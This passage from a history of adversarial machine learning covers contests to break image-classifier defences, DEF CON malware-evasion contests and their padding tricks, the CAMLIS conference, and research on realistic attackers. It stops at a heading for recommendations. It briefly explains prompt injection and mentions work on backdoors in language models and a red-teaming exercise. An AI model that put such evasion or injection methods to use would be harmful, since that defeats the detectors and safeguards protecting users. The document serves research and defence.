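Within months, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind ran the missing test in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They treated the denoiser and the classifier behind it as one network with usable gradients and ran projected gradient descent on it, changing each pixel by at most 2 levels, half the smallest limit in the contest. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75% to zero. They also cut the runner-up's accuracy from 36% to 1%, although Xie's team had reported that attackers who knew about its random resizing could not completely break it.

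TSAIL's paper on the denoiser was nevertheless accepted at CVPR 2018, a leading computer vision conference. Liao and colleagues claimed that the denoiser made classifiers more robust to white-box attacks, but they had built those attacks against the classifier alone. They conceded in a footnote that the attacks were "oblivious" by Carlini and Wagner's definition, meaning the attacker doesn't know about the defence. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran standard projected gradient descent on the full system, changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels. Accuracy was again zero, and they could make the system give any label they chose every time.

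The contest result was still valid for the attackers it had tested. Uesato and colleagues credited the contest with driving progress against black-box attackers, who have no access to the model. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper from a follow-up contest, also described the denoiser as robust to existing attacks transferred from other models. But such attackers are weak. Athalye and Carlini noted that even a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use. In their experience, defences that fail white-box tests also tend to fail black-box ones.

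### Queries at NeurIPS 2018

NeurIPS hosted another contest the next year, and this time attackers could query each model. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) wrote that defending against the generic attacks of 2017 was much simpler than resisting attacks made for a specific model. Their rules allowed an attacker 1,000 queries per picture, and the model returned only its chosen label. Defences had to give the same answer to the same picture every time, which ruled out random resizing.

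They also stopped scoring defences by an average. For each picture, they found the smallest change that any of the five best attacks used to fool the model, and they scored the defence by the median size of these changes across all the pictures. Defenders therefore got no credit for stopping weak attacks. The defence track had 352 participants, and the two attack tracks had 96 and 63.

A team from the AI company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University won the defence track with a new form of adversarial training, and the second and third teams also used adversarial training. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who came second in the targeted track, noticed that the 2017 winners' denoising and resizing tended to remove fine-grained noise, so they concentrated on smoother, broader patterns. After the contest, the organisers tested the winning defences against four gradient-based attacks with full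 access to them, and the defences' improvement over the baseline models carried over to this test only "to a small extent".

### Birds, bicycles and no pixel limit

In September 2018, a group from Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest with no limit on how an attacker could change a picture. Brown and Olsson (2018) noted in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. An entrant could photograph a bird from an odd angle, render one with 3D software or edit several pictures together.

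The classifier had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, set out the proposed rules:

- To qualify, a defence had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. It could abstain on any attacker's picture.
- Attackers received the trained model and all its code.
- At least three people judged each attacking picture. If they all agreed that it clearly showed a bird and the model answered "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence was broken.
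- A single such mistake was enough.

The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool, and the other half would fund small prizes for attackers. The organisers left the total to be decided later. A review board would choose which defences were eligible for prizes, with some preference for those already accepted at peer-reviewed venues, though a team could also fund the attackers' prize itself. Attackers needed an email address linked to a paper on the preprint site arXiv, or had to write to the board. These rules reduced the amount of human judging needed but made entry easier for people who had already published.

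The organisers of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* wanted someone to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up before they opened the contest. They knew that this would prove little, and showed that adding random noise to the picture and hiding the model's confidence stopped both of the attacks that altered individual pixels, without making the model any more secure. According to the leaderboard, an undefended network correctly classified 1.6% of the pictures from one of these attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, who had helped to break the 2017 winners, submitted a network that scored 100% on all three.

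In April 2020, the organisers were still checking that entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest, in which attackers would have been free to respond to each defence. The contest apparently never opened, and the software index Ecosyste.ms shows no change to the code after September 2020. No academic venue hosted it. The warm-up produced another high score, but only against attacks that everyone had seen in advance.

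### Malware that still has to run

The malware contests began at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, rather than at an academic conference. The security companies Endgame and VMRay and the antivirus tester MRG Effitas launched the first one at the convention's AI Village in August 2019. They announced it in *Endgame, MRG Effitas and VMRay Partner on Machine Learning Static Evasion Contest* (GlobeNewswire, 2019).

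Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to get them past three detectors that inspect a file without running it. They had full access to the detectors' code and parameters, and scored one point for each detector that a file evaded, up to 150. Each altered file had to do the same thing as the original, which the organisers checked by running it in VMRay's sandbox, an isolated system that records a program's behaviour. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, originally an Endgame post, explains that this is harder than attacking images because changing one byte can stop a program from working, whereas an image with one changed pixel is still an image. Endgame wanted academics to notice this difference because most of them studied images.

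MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered and 11 got at least one file past a detector. William Fleshman reached 150 points on 28 August, a few hours before another contestant did, and won a graphics card. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reports a provisional score of 133 points for Jakub Debski, the company's chief product officer.

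Most successful contestants padded the files with extra data, added sections copied from harmless programs, or compressed the files with tools that hide their contents. Copying harmless material into malware works much like adding good words to spam. One of the three detectors was designed to ignore evidence that a file is harmless, which should have made the copied material less useful, but Fleshman still got all 50 files past it.

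The scores are weak evidence about commercial antivirus products. The organisers had set the detectors to catch all 50 original files, which made two detectors flag more than half of harmless files. The detectors had none of the other protections that a product would include. MRG Effitas found that traditional signature scanning still caught most of the files with padding at the end, though files with added sections also fooled some commercial machine learning detectors. For about the first three weeks, the platform sometimes rejected working files and accepted broken ones, and some contestants wrongly believed that they had a perfect score.

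The 2020 contest, which Microsoft helped to run, added a track for defenders. If attackers tied, the one who had sent the detectors the fewest queries won. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, participants became more cautious and submitted files much more slowly. The security blog Embrace The Red, which entered that year, describes adding a home-made signature in Microsoft's name to the malware. *Against All Odds* (2020), a paper by the winners of the defence track, describes their entry and credits "diversification" in its title.

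### What the winners gained

The NIPS 2017 competition was open to people who were not established in the field. The teams described in the report included employees of Sony Mobile and the music app company Smule, a member of Yale's physics department, and Berdibekov, listed as an "Independent Scholar". They became co-authors of the report with Goodfellow, so a high rank could lead to a publication. The scoring rule therefore affected who received academic credit. Moraes, whose defence performed best in the worst case, came 24th and was not a co-author.

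The contestants with the clearest later success already belonged to research groups. Yinpeng Dong of the TSAIL team was on the team that placed second in the non-targeted track in 2018, and he helped organise the 2021 ICML workshop. Xie helped organise that year's ICLR workshop, and Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy recommended a $265,000 grant for his early-career research at UC Santa Cruz. But Xie's contest defence had also been accepted at ICLR, and both researchers might have had the same careers without the contests.

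It is harder to tell what happened to winners with no publication record. Neither of the NeurIPS reports covers entrants' later careers, and MRG Effitas did not track them for the 2019 malware contest. None of the three mentions anyone who was hired because of a result. Berdibekov's co-authorship is the best evidence that a contest helped an outsider, but it does not show that he went on to a research career.

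The malware contests offered less academic credit. Fleshman, who won in 2019, had to publish the solution to claim the prize and did so in a blog post. This could impress a security employer, but a university hiring committee would probably give it little weight. Academics sometimes used blogs too. A team at a Brazilian university shared its first impressions of the 2020 contest on its blog instead of at a scientific venue, and recalled finding the 2019 contest while reading "random tweets" (UFPR, 2020).

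## CAMLIS and research by practitioners, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Keegan Hines and Hyrum Anderson started CAMLIS for data scientists who work in security. Hines wrote in *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security* that there were many conferences on cybersecurity and on machine learning, but that the overlap was "sparse and difficult to find". AISec had covered some of that overlap since 2008, but it was a workshop for research papers, which many people in industry had little time or reason to write.

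Hines and Anderson organised the first meeting at short notice, but it still attracted sponsors, more than a dozen speakers from industry and about 100 attendees from across the United States. The talks covered deep learning, clustering and the difficulty of running these methods on very large amounts of security data.

### What the rules asked of authors and their employers

A data scientist at a security company usually works with data that belongs to the employer or its customers, so the submission rules affected who could take part. In 2019 the conference asked only for a title and an abstract of up to 500 words (CAMLIS, 2019), so an applicant could describe a detector in general terms without sharing its training files. The organisers also accepted talks given elsewhere since January, so a speaker might need to clear the material with an employer only once. The employer did have to accept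 publicity, because the organisers recorded the 20-minute talks and put them online. They encouraged speakers to document their work afterwards, but a blog post was enough.

These rules gave reviewers only 500 words to judge, which was enough to tell whether a problem was interesting but hardly enough to tell whether the speaker had tested the detector properly.

Two years later, CAMLIS (2021) introduced full papers, and proceedings that academic search engines could index. Review was double-blind. The organisers preferred papers of six to ten pages and wanted a clear description of the data, the model settings and the evaluation. They strongly encouraged authors to release code and data but did not require it. Company staff could therefore publish without releasing the company's files, as long as they were allowed to describe them. Even a description could be sensitive, because it could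 help attackers learn what a detector examines. It could also undermine the double-blind review if only one company was likely to have such data.

Anyone who couldn't get approval for a paper could still submit a two-page abstract and give a talk. The organizers listed "machine learning models as attack surface" among the topics in their call but did not ask for a threat model.

The proceedings gave practitioners a publication that academics could cite. CAMLIS also partnered with an ACM journal, *Digital Threats: Research and Practice*, so that researchers could submit their accepted papers to a special issue. *Applied Machine Learning for Information Security* (Samtani, Raff and Anderson, 2024) introduced that issue, which came out in spring 2024, more than two years after the partnership began, a long delay for practitioners whose products change every few months.

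By 2025, CAMLIS chose papers for its proceedings independently of talks, according to its *CFP FAQ* (2025). These papers had to add something new to the authors' other published work, but they could already have been posted on a preprint site. CAMLIS still welcomed extended abstracts, so practitioners could speak without publishing a paper.

### Who took part

CAMLIS's 2019 programme lists 19 talks and gives no university as any speaker's employer. Four talks came from the security company FireEye, and two each from Sophos and Endgame. Others came from CrowdStrike, Cylance, Carbon Black, Intel, NVIDIA and the bank Capital One. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, sent one speaker. The organisers had invited academics and offered travel grants to students, but academics probably gained little from a talk that did not lead to a publication.

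Universities became more visible once CAMLIS had proceedings to edit. The editors of the first volume, *Proceedings of the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security* (2022), were Edward Raff of the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, Anderson (by then at Microsoft) and Sagar Samtani of Indiana University. Lauren Deason of Meta replaced Anderson for the next volume (2023), and Ethan Rudd of Google joined for the third (2024). Rudd had been on the 2019 programme as an employee of Sophos. Raff edited or co-edited all five volumes up to 2025.

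The conference meets in Arlington, Virginia, near Washington, and invites staff of government laboratories. CSIAC's *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security (CAMLIS)* (2023), a notice from a US Defense Department information centre, lists that year's hosts as Meta, Indiana University, Booz Allen and Google, which were also the editors' employers. The 2024 meeting sold out, according to CAMLIS's *Registration FAQ* (2025), which also offered a free live stream to people who could not attend. A ticket to the main conference in 2025 cost $399.99, according to GovEvents' *Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS)* (2025), but one speaker for each accepted paper or poster got in free.

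### Describing malware and tracing processes

Much of the early work addressed problems analysts face after a detector raises an alarm. In 2019 Felipe Ducau and four colleagues at Sophos spoke about describing malware with tags. Antivirus companies name malware by family, but the names differ between companies and often reveal little about what the program does. The related paper, *Automatic Malware Description via Attribute Tagging and Similarity Embedding* (2019), proposes a fixed set of tags for kinds of malicious behaviour and trains a model to predict them for new files. The model also places each file in a space where programs that behave alike are close together, so analysts can look up similar malware.

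Another talk that year was about attacks that may involve no malicious file. Attackers increasingly use tools already installed on a Windows computer, a practice called living off the land. For example, the Petya malware of 2017 used Windows' own task scheduler and command-line tools to run itself and cover its tracks. Each step can look like ordinary administration, so *ProblemChild* (Filar and French, 2020) examined which program had started which. It is normal for Word or PowerShell, a scripting tool, to be running, but suspicious for Word to start PowerShell.

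Their system works in four steps:

1. A classifier gives each pair of parent and child programs a score $w$ between 0 and 1, using features such as the command that started the child, how long it ran and whether it had administrator rights.
2. A second score $p$, also between 0 and 1, measures how common the pair is on the local network.
3. An algorithm groups linked programs into chains, using the classifier's scores as the strength of each link.
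4. The system gives each pair in a chain an anomaly score of

$$w(1-p),$$

and reports the chain if its highest score reaches a threshold.

If the classifier gives a pair a score of 0.9 and the pair is rare on the network, with $p = 0.1$, the anomaly score is 0.81. At a company where administrators' scripts produce the same pair every day, $p$ might be 0.8 and the anomaly score only 0.18. Filar and French found that a threshold of 0.38 kept false positives below 3%, so the system would report the pair in the first case and ignore it in the second.

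The training data included three days of activity on Endgame's workstations and servers. For malicious examples, the researchers ran malware from criminal groups and scripts that imitate known attack techniques. They tested the system on two more days of company data and a simulated attack in the style of APT3, a Chinese hacking group. The system reduced about 50,000 events to 40 suspicious groups of roughly four to six events each.

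An analyst can read 40 groups in a morning. But Filar and French did not report how many of the 40 were real attacks, so the figure is a better measure of work saved than of accuracy. The system completely missed some techniques, such as creating a new user account, because starting a program was not their main sign. Filar and French also pointed out that the attacker was unrealistically easy to see because nobody was using the machines during the simulated attack.

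The attack came from a 2018 exercise designed to test other products, so it was not adaptive either. An attacker who knew how ProblemChild worked could lower the anomaly score by favouring pairs of programs that the target's administrators run every day.

The company data was useful mainly because it exposed false positives, most of which came from one administrator's machine, where PowerShell scripts pushed out updates and automated other jobs. A researcher who collected harmless activity from a few idle computers would probably have missed this problem, which a customer would have run into on the first day.

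### A harder test for malware detectors

By 2023 some CAMLIS authors were trying to close the gap between company data and academic data. Security companies care about tiny improvements because their detectors run on hundreds of millions of machines. If 100 million machines each check one new harmless file a day, cutting the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points prevents 100,000 false alarms daily. Academics can rarely measure such a change. On 10,000 test files, a detector that improves from 99.64% accuracy to 99.74% makes 26 mistakes instead of 36, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

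Patel, Lu and colleagues noted in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (2023) that academic datasets typically contain tens of thousands of programs, while companies use tens of millions. Companies had begun to release larger datasets, but researchers often needed a licence costing $400,000 a year to get the original files. Patel and colleagues therefore tried to make a small test harder, so that differences between detectors would be larger.

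Malware comes in families of related programs. If the same family is in both the training files and the test files, a detector can do well by recognizing families it saw in training. Patel and colleagues collected 10,000 samples from each of 184 families in a free malware archive, and took harmless files from EMBER, Endgame's public dataset. They trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on one family at a time and measured what share of every other family it detected. The results form a 184-by-184 table, $M$.

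They then searched at random for ten training families and ten different test families such that, for every training family $t$ and test family $v$,

$$|M_{t,v} - \tau| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\tau$ is the intended difficulty: 0.9 for an easy test, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.25 for a hard one. The tolerance $\epsilon$ started at 0.05, and the search loosened it if it could not find enough families. Patel and colleagues made ten tests at each level and used them on four detectors:

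| Detector | Usual test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte n-grams (short sequences of bytes) | 94.9% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 58.5% |
| MalConv | 91.1% | 85.9% | 63.8% | 44.7% |
| MalConvGCT, an extended version | 93.3% | 83.4% | 61.5% | 33.5% |
| XGBoost with features chosen by experts | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |

XGBoost had almost no room to improve on the usual test but plenty on the hard one. The tests were also hard for detectors that work quite differently from MalConv, which matters because researchers will normally want to test a better detector than the one used to build the tests. Patel and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training MalConv on the ten families that had been least useful for recognizing others, but it failed because MalConv learned those ten and caught almost nothing else.

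MalConvGCT beats MalConv on the usual test but does worse on all three new ones, so a researcher could choose a different detector depending on the test. Patel and colleagues did not check which ranking would hold on a company's own data. Their method makes differences easier to see, but someone with access to company data still has to confirm that the differences matter.

The team's six members came from a university (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County), a company (Booz Allen Hamilton) and a US government research centre (the Laboratory for Physical Sciences). Raff, one of the six, was also an editor of that year's proceedings. Double-blind review offers some protection against favouritism in such cases, but less in a small field where people recognize each other's work.

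### From malware to language models

CAMLIS had talks on attacking machine learning systems before chatbots became popular. One session in 2019 had four talks on attacking or protecting malware detectors, including one from FireEye on planting backdoors in them. Endgame, which had two other talks on the programme, had helped run the first malware evasion contest that summer.

The subject matter then shifted toward language models. Both talks that Sophos posted from the conference in 2023 were about them. One covered using a large model to train a smaller one to filter websites, and the other measuring how well language models do security work. For another edition, Sophos announced a talk by Tamás Vörös on disarming language models with hidden backdoors.

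Hines, the co-founder, and five co-authors published a defence against prompt injection at CAMLIS 2024. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow the attacker instead of the user. The defence, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper by researchers elsewhere on limiting the risk when language models use software tools, cites the CAMLIS paper.

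CAMLIS's 2025 proceedings, *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security* (2025), contain 14 papers. Six are about attacking, testing or protecting learning systems, including a method for putting backdoors in language models and a framework for quickly deploying protection against new attacks on these models. A seventh shows how AI agents could make scam phone calls. Only one paper has "malware" in its title, compared with eight of the 19 talks in 2019. Talks and published papers are not quite equivalent, but the change is large.

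The topics changed more than the people did, and several researchers continued their careers in security by working on language models. Bobby Filar, who had presented ProblemChild, co-wrote a 2025 paper on using language models to write rules for detecting attacks. Konstantin Berlin and Scott Coull also appear in both years.

CAMLIS 2024 also brought in people from outside the profession. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems, held a red-teaming exercise there with a US government partner it has not named. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants first had to qualify online. Any adult living in the United States could apply, and 457 people enrolled. Entrants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser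 invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers.

The 30 highest scorers came to Arlington, where they split into two teams and attacked office software from four model owners. One product generated video, and another answered questions about documents. The teams looked for six kinds of risk from a NIST list and judged whether the list was useful for this sort of testing. The exercise was partly a response to critics of in-house testing, who say it misses problems because it is not blinded enough, favours the developer's own categories of harm, or relies on testers who are too alike.

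The exercise gave at least one participant a way into the field. In *Red Teaming 2*, a post on a Williams College website, the participant described meeting people from NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the White House science office, Microsoft and Meta. Entrants needed no paper, degree or employer in security to qualify, but they had to be free to travel.

### CAMLIS Red

In October 2025 the organisers added CAMLIS Red, a one-day workshop with its own tickets. Its scope was wider than the red teaming its name suggests. CAMLIS (2025) invited talks on detecting threats with AI, defending AI systems, and using AI tools to attack or protect networks. The organisers wanted "operational field notes over research-motivated experiments", and every talk had to describe something tested in the field. Talks lasted 15 or 20 minutes, and the workshop published no proceedings.

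This arrangement benefits employers in that the speaker does not have to write a formal paper or release any data. But an account of how a defence performs in daily use may be more sensitive than a laboratory experiment, because it can reveal what the company fails to catch.

Kennedy and colleagues presented their account of the 2024 exercise at CAMLIS Red. In the short written version, they explain how they chose participants and set the tasks, but do not name the four model owners or report how many attacks worked. Readers can use it to organise a similar exercise, but not to judge how secure the products were.

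Work on the same subject at the main conference was more academic. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argued that testers concentrate too much on flaws in single models and overlook how models, users and other software interact. They proposed also testing the whole system, from its design onwards, with teams that combine technical and social expertise. Security practitioners already think about company networks in a similar way, since a small weakness in one program may matter only because of what the program is connected to.

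### What private data can and cannot prove

The best argument for CAMLIS is that its speakers know which mistakes cause serious problems in practice. Filar and French knew that a detector is useless if it floods analysts with alarms, however many attacks it catches. Patel and colleagues knew that a difference of 0.1 percentage points could matter. Academic researchers studying attacks on image classifiers rarely had to consider such problems, and later surveys of what companies do about attacks on their models gave researchers further reason to ask about them.

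But outsiders often can't check the results. In the ProblemChild experiment, the simulated APT3 attack came from a public dataset, but the record of ordinary activity at Endgame is private, so nobody else can measure the false positives on the same data. Readers have to trust the company's staff about false positives, which is where the private data was most valuable.

This matters even more for defences. Researchers broke so many defences for image classifiers largely because they could get the code or rebuild it. CAMLIS has encouraged authors to share code since 2021, but outsiders cannot attack a company's private detector with full knowledge of how it works. The defence may go unrefuted in the literature for years simply because nobody could test it.

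Companies also have commercial reasons to present at CAMLIS. Mindgard, an AI security company, announced in *CAMLIS 2025* (2025) that it would exhibit at the conference and present its research there. Kyadige, in *Sophos AI team to present at CAMLIS*, said that Sophos took part because it believed in open research. That may well be true, but conference talks also advertise a company and help it recruit, so a vendor has little reason to approve a talk about a test in which its product did badly.

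Still, the work from CAMLIS is more candid than one might expect. Filar and French listed the attacks their system missed. CrowdStrike and FireEye, which both sold malware detection, gave talks on attacks against malware detectors. Outsiders can't see the work that employers never let their staff submit, so they can't tell how typical this candour is.

Private data is therefore better evidence of a problem than of a solution. If a company reports that its detector mistakes an administrator's scripts for an attack, others can look for the same fault in their own systems, and the company had no obvious reason to invent it. But outsiders cannot check a claim that the detector beats the alternatives without the data or a public test that resembles it.

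Practitioners were wary of sales talk. In December 2025 the organisers of a new conference, [un]prompted, began looking for speakers on AI and security. "Let's take AI back from the marketers," they wrote in [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2025). They offered 20-minute talks, as CAMLIS does, and encouraged live demonstrations. In a demonstration, the audience can see a system work without seeing the company's data, but the speaker chooses which attack to show.

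## The dispute over realistic attackers, 2018 to 2023

CAMLIS speakers worked on the malware and intrusions that their customers faced, but most research on adversarial examples concerned an attacker who makes tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph. By 2018, some machine learning researchers doubted that anyone had a reason to attack that way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped to popularise the practice of limiting the attacker to small pixel changes.

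### What real attackers need

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a real system that matched each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |
| Anything that carries a certain content | A spammer has to deliver an advertisement |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | Someone on a banned list disguises their face without alarming the guards |
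| A given item, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| A given item, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |

The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with that to see the fight. Some attackers would benefit from less noticeable changes, but Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of an attacker who needed the change to be invisible. Yet well over fifty recent defence papers had assumed an attacker who is given a random picture and can change it only slightly, a setting closest to the last row.

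Authors often justified this with the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against any classifier. Self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs over.

A defence against small changes can even help a lazy attacker who submits ordinary pictures and waits for a mistake. Adversarial training had lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on ordinary pictures by 7.9 points, so this attacker would succeed about once in 8 tries instead of once in 21. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the same group's network for digits, which nobody had yet broken within its bound. It got every picture wrong when they altered the background and left the digit readable. Drawing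 a line across the picture at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries. The network's designers had never promised that it would resist such changes, but Goodfellow had originally hoped that a solution to the small-change problem would carry over to other problems, and the best solution so far had not done so.

Goodfellow disagreed with part of the argument and added his own notes to the paper. He thought that the number of mistakes a model makes matters less than whether an attacker can find them reliably, and that designers should weigh a defence by how often they expect attackers. Suppose that a defence costs $c$ points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $g$ points under attack, and that attackers supply a share $a$ of the inputs. The defence is worth having when

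$$a g > (1-a)c, \quad \text{or} \quad a > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

For the CIFAR-10 network, $c$ is 7.9 and $g$ is at most 45.8, so attackers would have to supply at least 15% of the inputs. The threshold for logit pairing, the paper's own example, was only 7.1%, but other researchers soon cast doubt on that defence, and a lower $g$ would raise the threshold. Researchers also had little idea what share of any real product's inputs, $a$, came from attackers.

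Gilmer and colleagues asked authors either to base their threat model on a real system or to give a reason for the work other than security. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also questioned how well the usual threat model applied to deployed systems.

### What practitioners reported

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organizations how they protected their machine learning systems. They interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each, though at some the same person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, ten worked in cybersecurity and none was a start-up.

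Each organization named the one attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, which is one too many, but this hardly changes the ranking. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. Only five organizations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so the ranking probably reflects publicity as much as experience. One security analyst said that attacks on learning systems looked "futuristic" and was far more worried about phishing and ordinary malware.

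For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and had them draw their systems. Two large multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Participants often confused attacks on machine learning with other security problems, and might start talking about evasion and end up discussing cryptographic keys. They also thought about whole workflows with several components, while researchers usually studied one model on its own.

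The same group then tried to find out how often attacks happen. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) had seen someone get around an AI system, and described it as follows:

| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
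| Other attacks unrelated to learning | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Even the five attacks on learning were not all clear cases. Two of the evasion reports concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job applicants spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. In the clearest poisoning case, workers who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

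Five out of 139 is not a reliable attack rate. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one for a robustness testing tool, which probably attracted people already interested in attacks. But companies may never notice a successful attack, and some of the nine vague replies may describe real ones. Another participant, answering a different question, had seen users test comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then share what they found. These users were doing by hand something very close to the good word attack of 2005.

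Participants who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that attackers couldn't access the inputs, and seven doubted that anyone would try to attack. Participants who knew more about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about it, perhaps because they understood the danger better or because they had studied the subject out of concern.

### Common faults in security papers

Unrealistic tests were also common in research that used machine learning to catch attackers. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences for ten faults. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the faults. These were the most common:

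| Fault, at least partly present | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The data does not represent the real problem | 90% |
| Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 73% |
| The threat model ignores attacks on the learning system | over 50% |
| The authors test only in the laboratory | over 50% |
| The performance measure does not suit the task | over 50% |

Arp and colleagues showed how much the first fault can matter by training two detectors of malicious Android apps. They took 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. One detector, Drebin, caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught only 84.6%. The address play.google.com had been one of the strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. Its overall accuracy fell only from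 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless, so that number alone would not have revealed the problem.

The 30 papers were chosen to cover many topics, not at random, so the percentages are rough. But a survey received replies about 13 of the papers, and every respondent agreed that their paper might have at least one of the faults.

These results support both sides of the dispute. Practitioners could cite the laboratory tests, but more than half of the papers also neglected attackers who might target the learning system itself, even though their subjects included malware and network intrusion. Arp and colleagues recommended testing against adaptive attackers, with white-box access where possible.

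### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made the best-known statement of the practitioners' case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, presented at the first SaTML conference in February 2023. They argued that attackers mostly use simple tricks, so companies have little reason to prioritise the defences researchers propose. Four of the six authors worked in industry: one at Meta, two at Norton, and the CAMLIS founder Hyrum Anderson at the AI security company Robust Intelligence. The idea grew out of a Dagstuhl seminar in July 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues recalled in their conference talk that the seminar had opened with Grosse presenting a survey of practitioners.

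Their first case study describes how Facebook stops spam. Someone who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers of defence:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, partly with the kind of deep learning models that researchers attack.

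An attacker who sends thousands of test pictures is likely to be stopped by the system's first layer. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get a different response to the same picture next time. These obstacles are a good reason to doubt black-box attacks that assume unlimited queries and clear answers. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they don't show the whole system is secure, and gave no figures for how much each layer catches.

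For the second case study, they looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and could not confidently classify 9,174 of those imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some had left out the logo. None of these changes requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks to defeat text recognition for decades.

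This is the paper's best evidence, but the sample contains only pages that confused the detector, so any page that fooled it completely would be missing. Also, no one can tell for certain how an attacker made a page just by looking at it. The paper acknowledged this second problem and ended by saying that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet!"

The third case study is a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got a perfect score. The organisers ranked them by how few queries they had sent:

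| Place | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Automated, probably with little human work |

Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it makes, and the winners made the fewest. But they needed detailed knowledge of web pages and took much longer than the person in third place. Elapsed time is also a crude measure, because the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. Still, a criminal might well prefer the third- or fourth-place approach.

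Apruzzese and colleagues then examined all 88 papers that the four leading security conferences had published from 2019 to 2021 on attacking or defending machine learning systems. Of these, 52% considered evasion, which only two of Kumar's 28 organizations had ranked as their top concern. While 63% used images as test data, only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% never mentioned costs. Since these were security conferences, the preference for images was not just a habit of machine learning reviewers. But the survey covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers turned down more realistic work or researchers rarely submitted it, perhaps because downloading images was easier than getting access to a company's spam filter.

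The authors made four recommendations:

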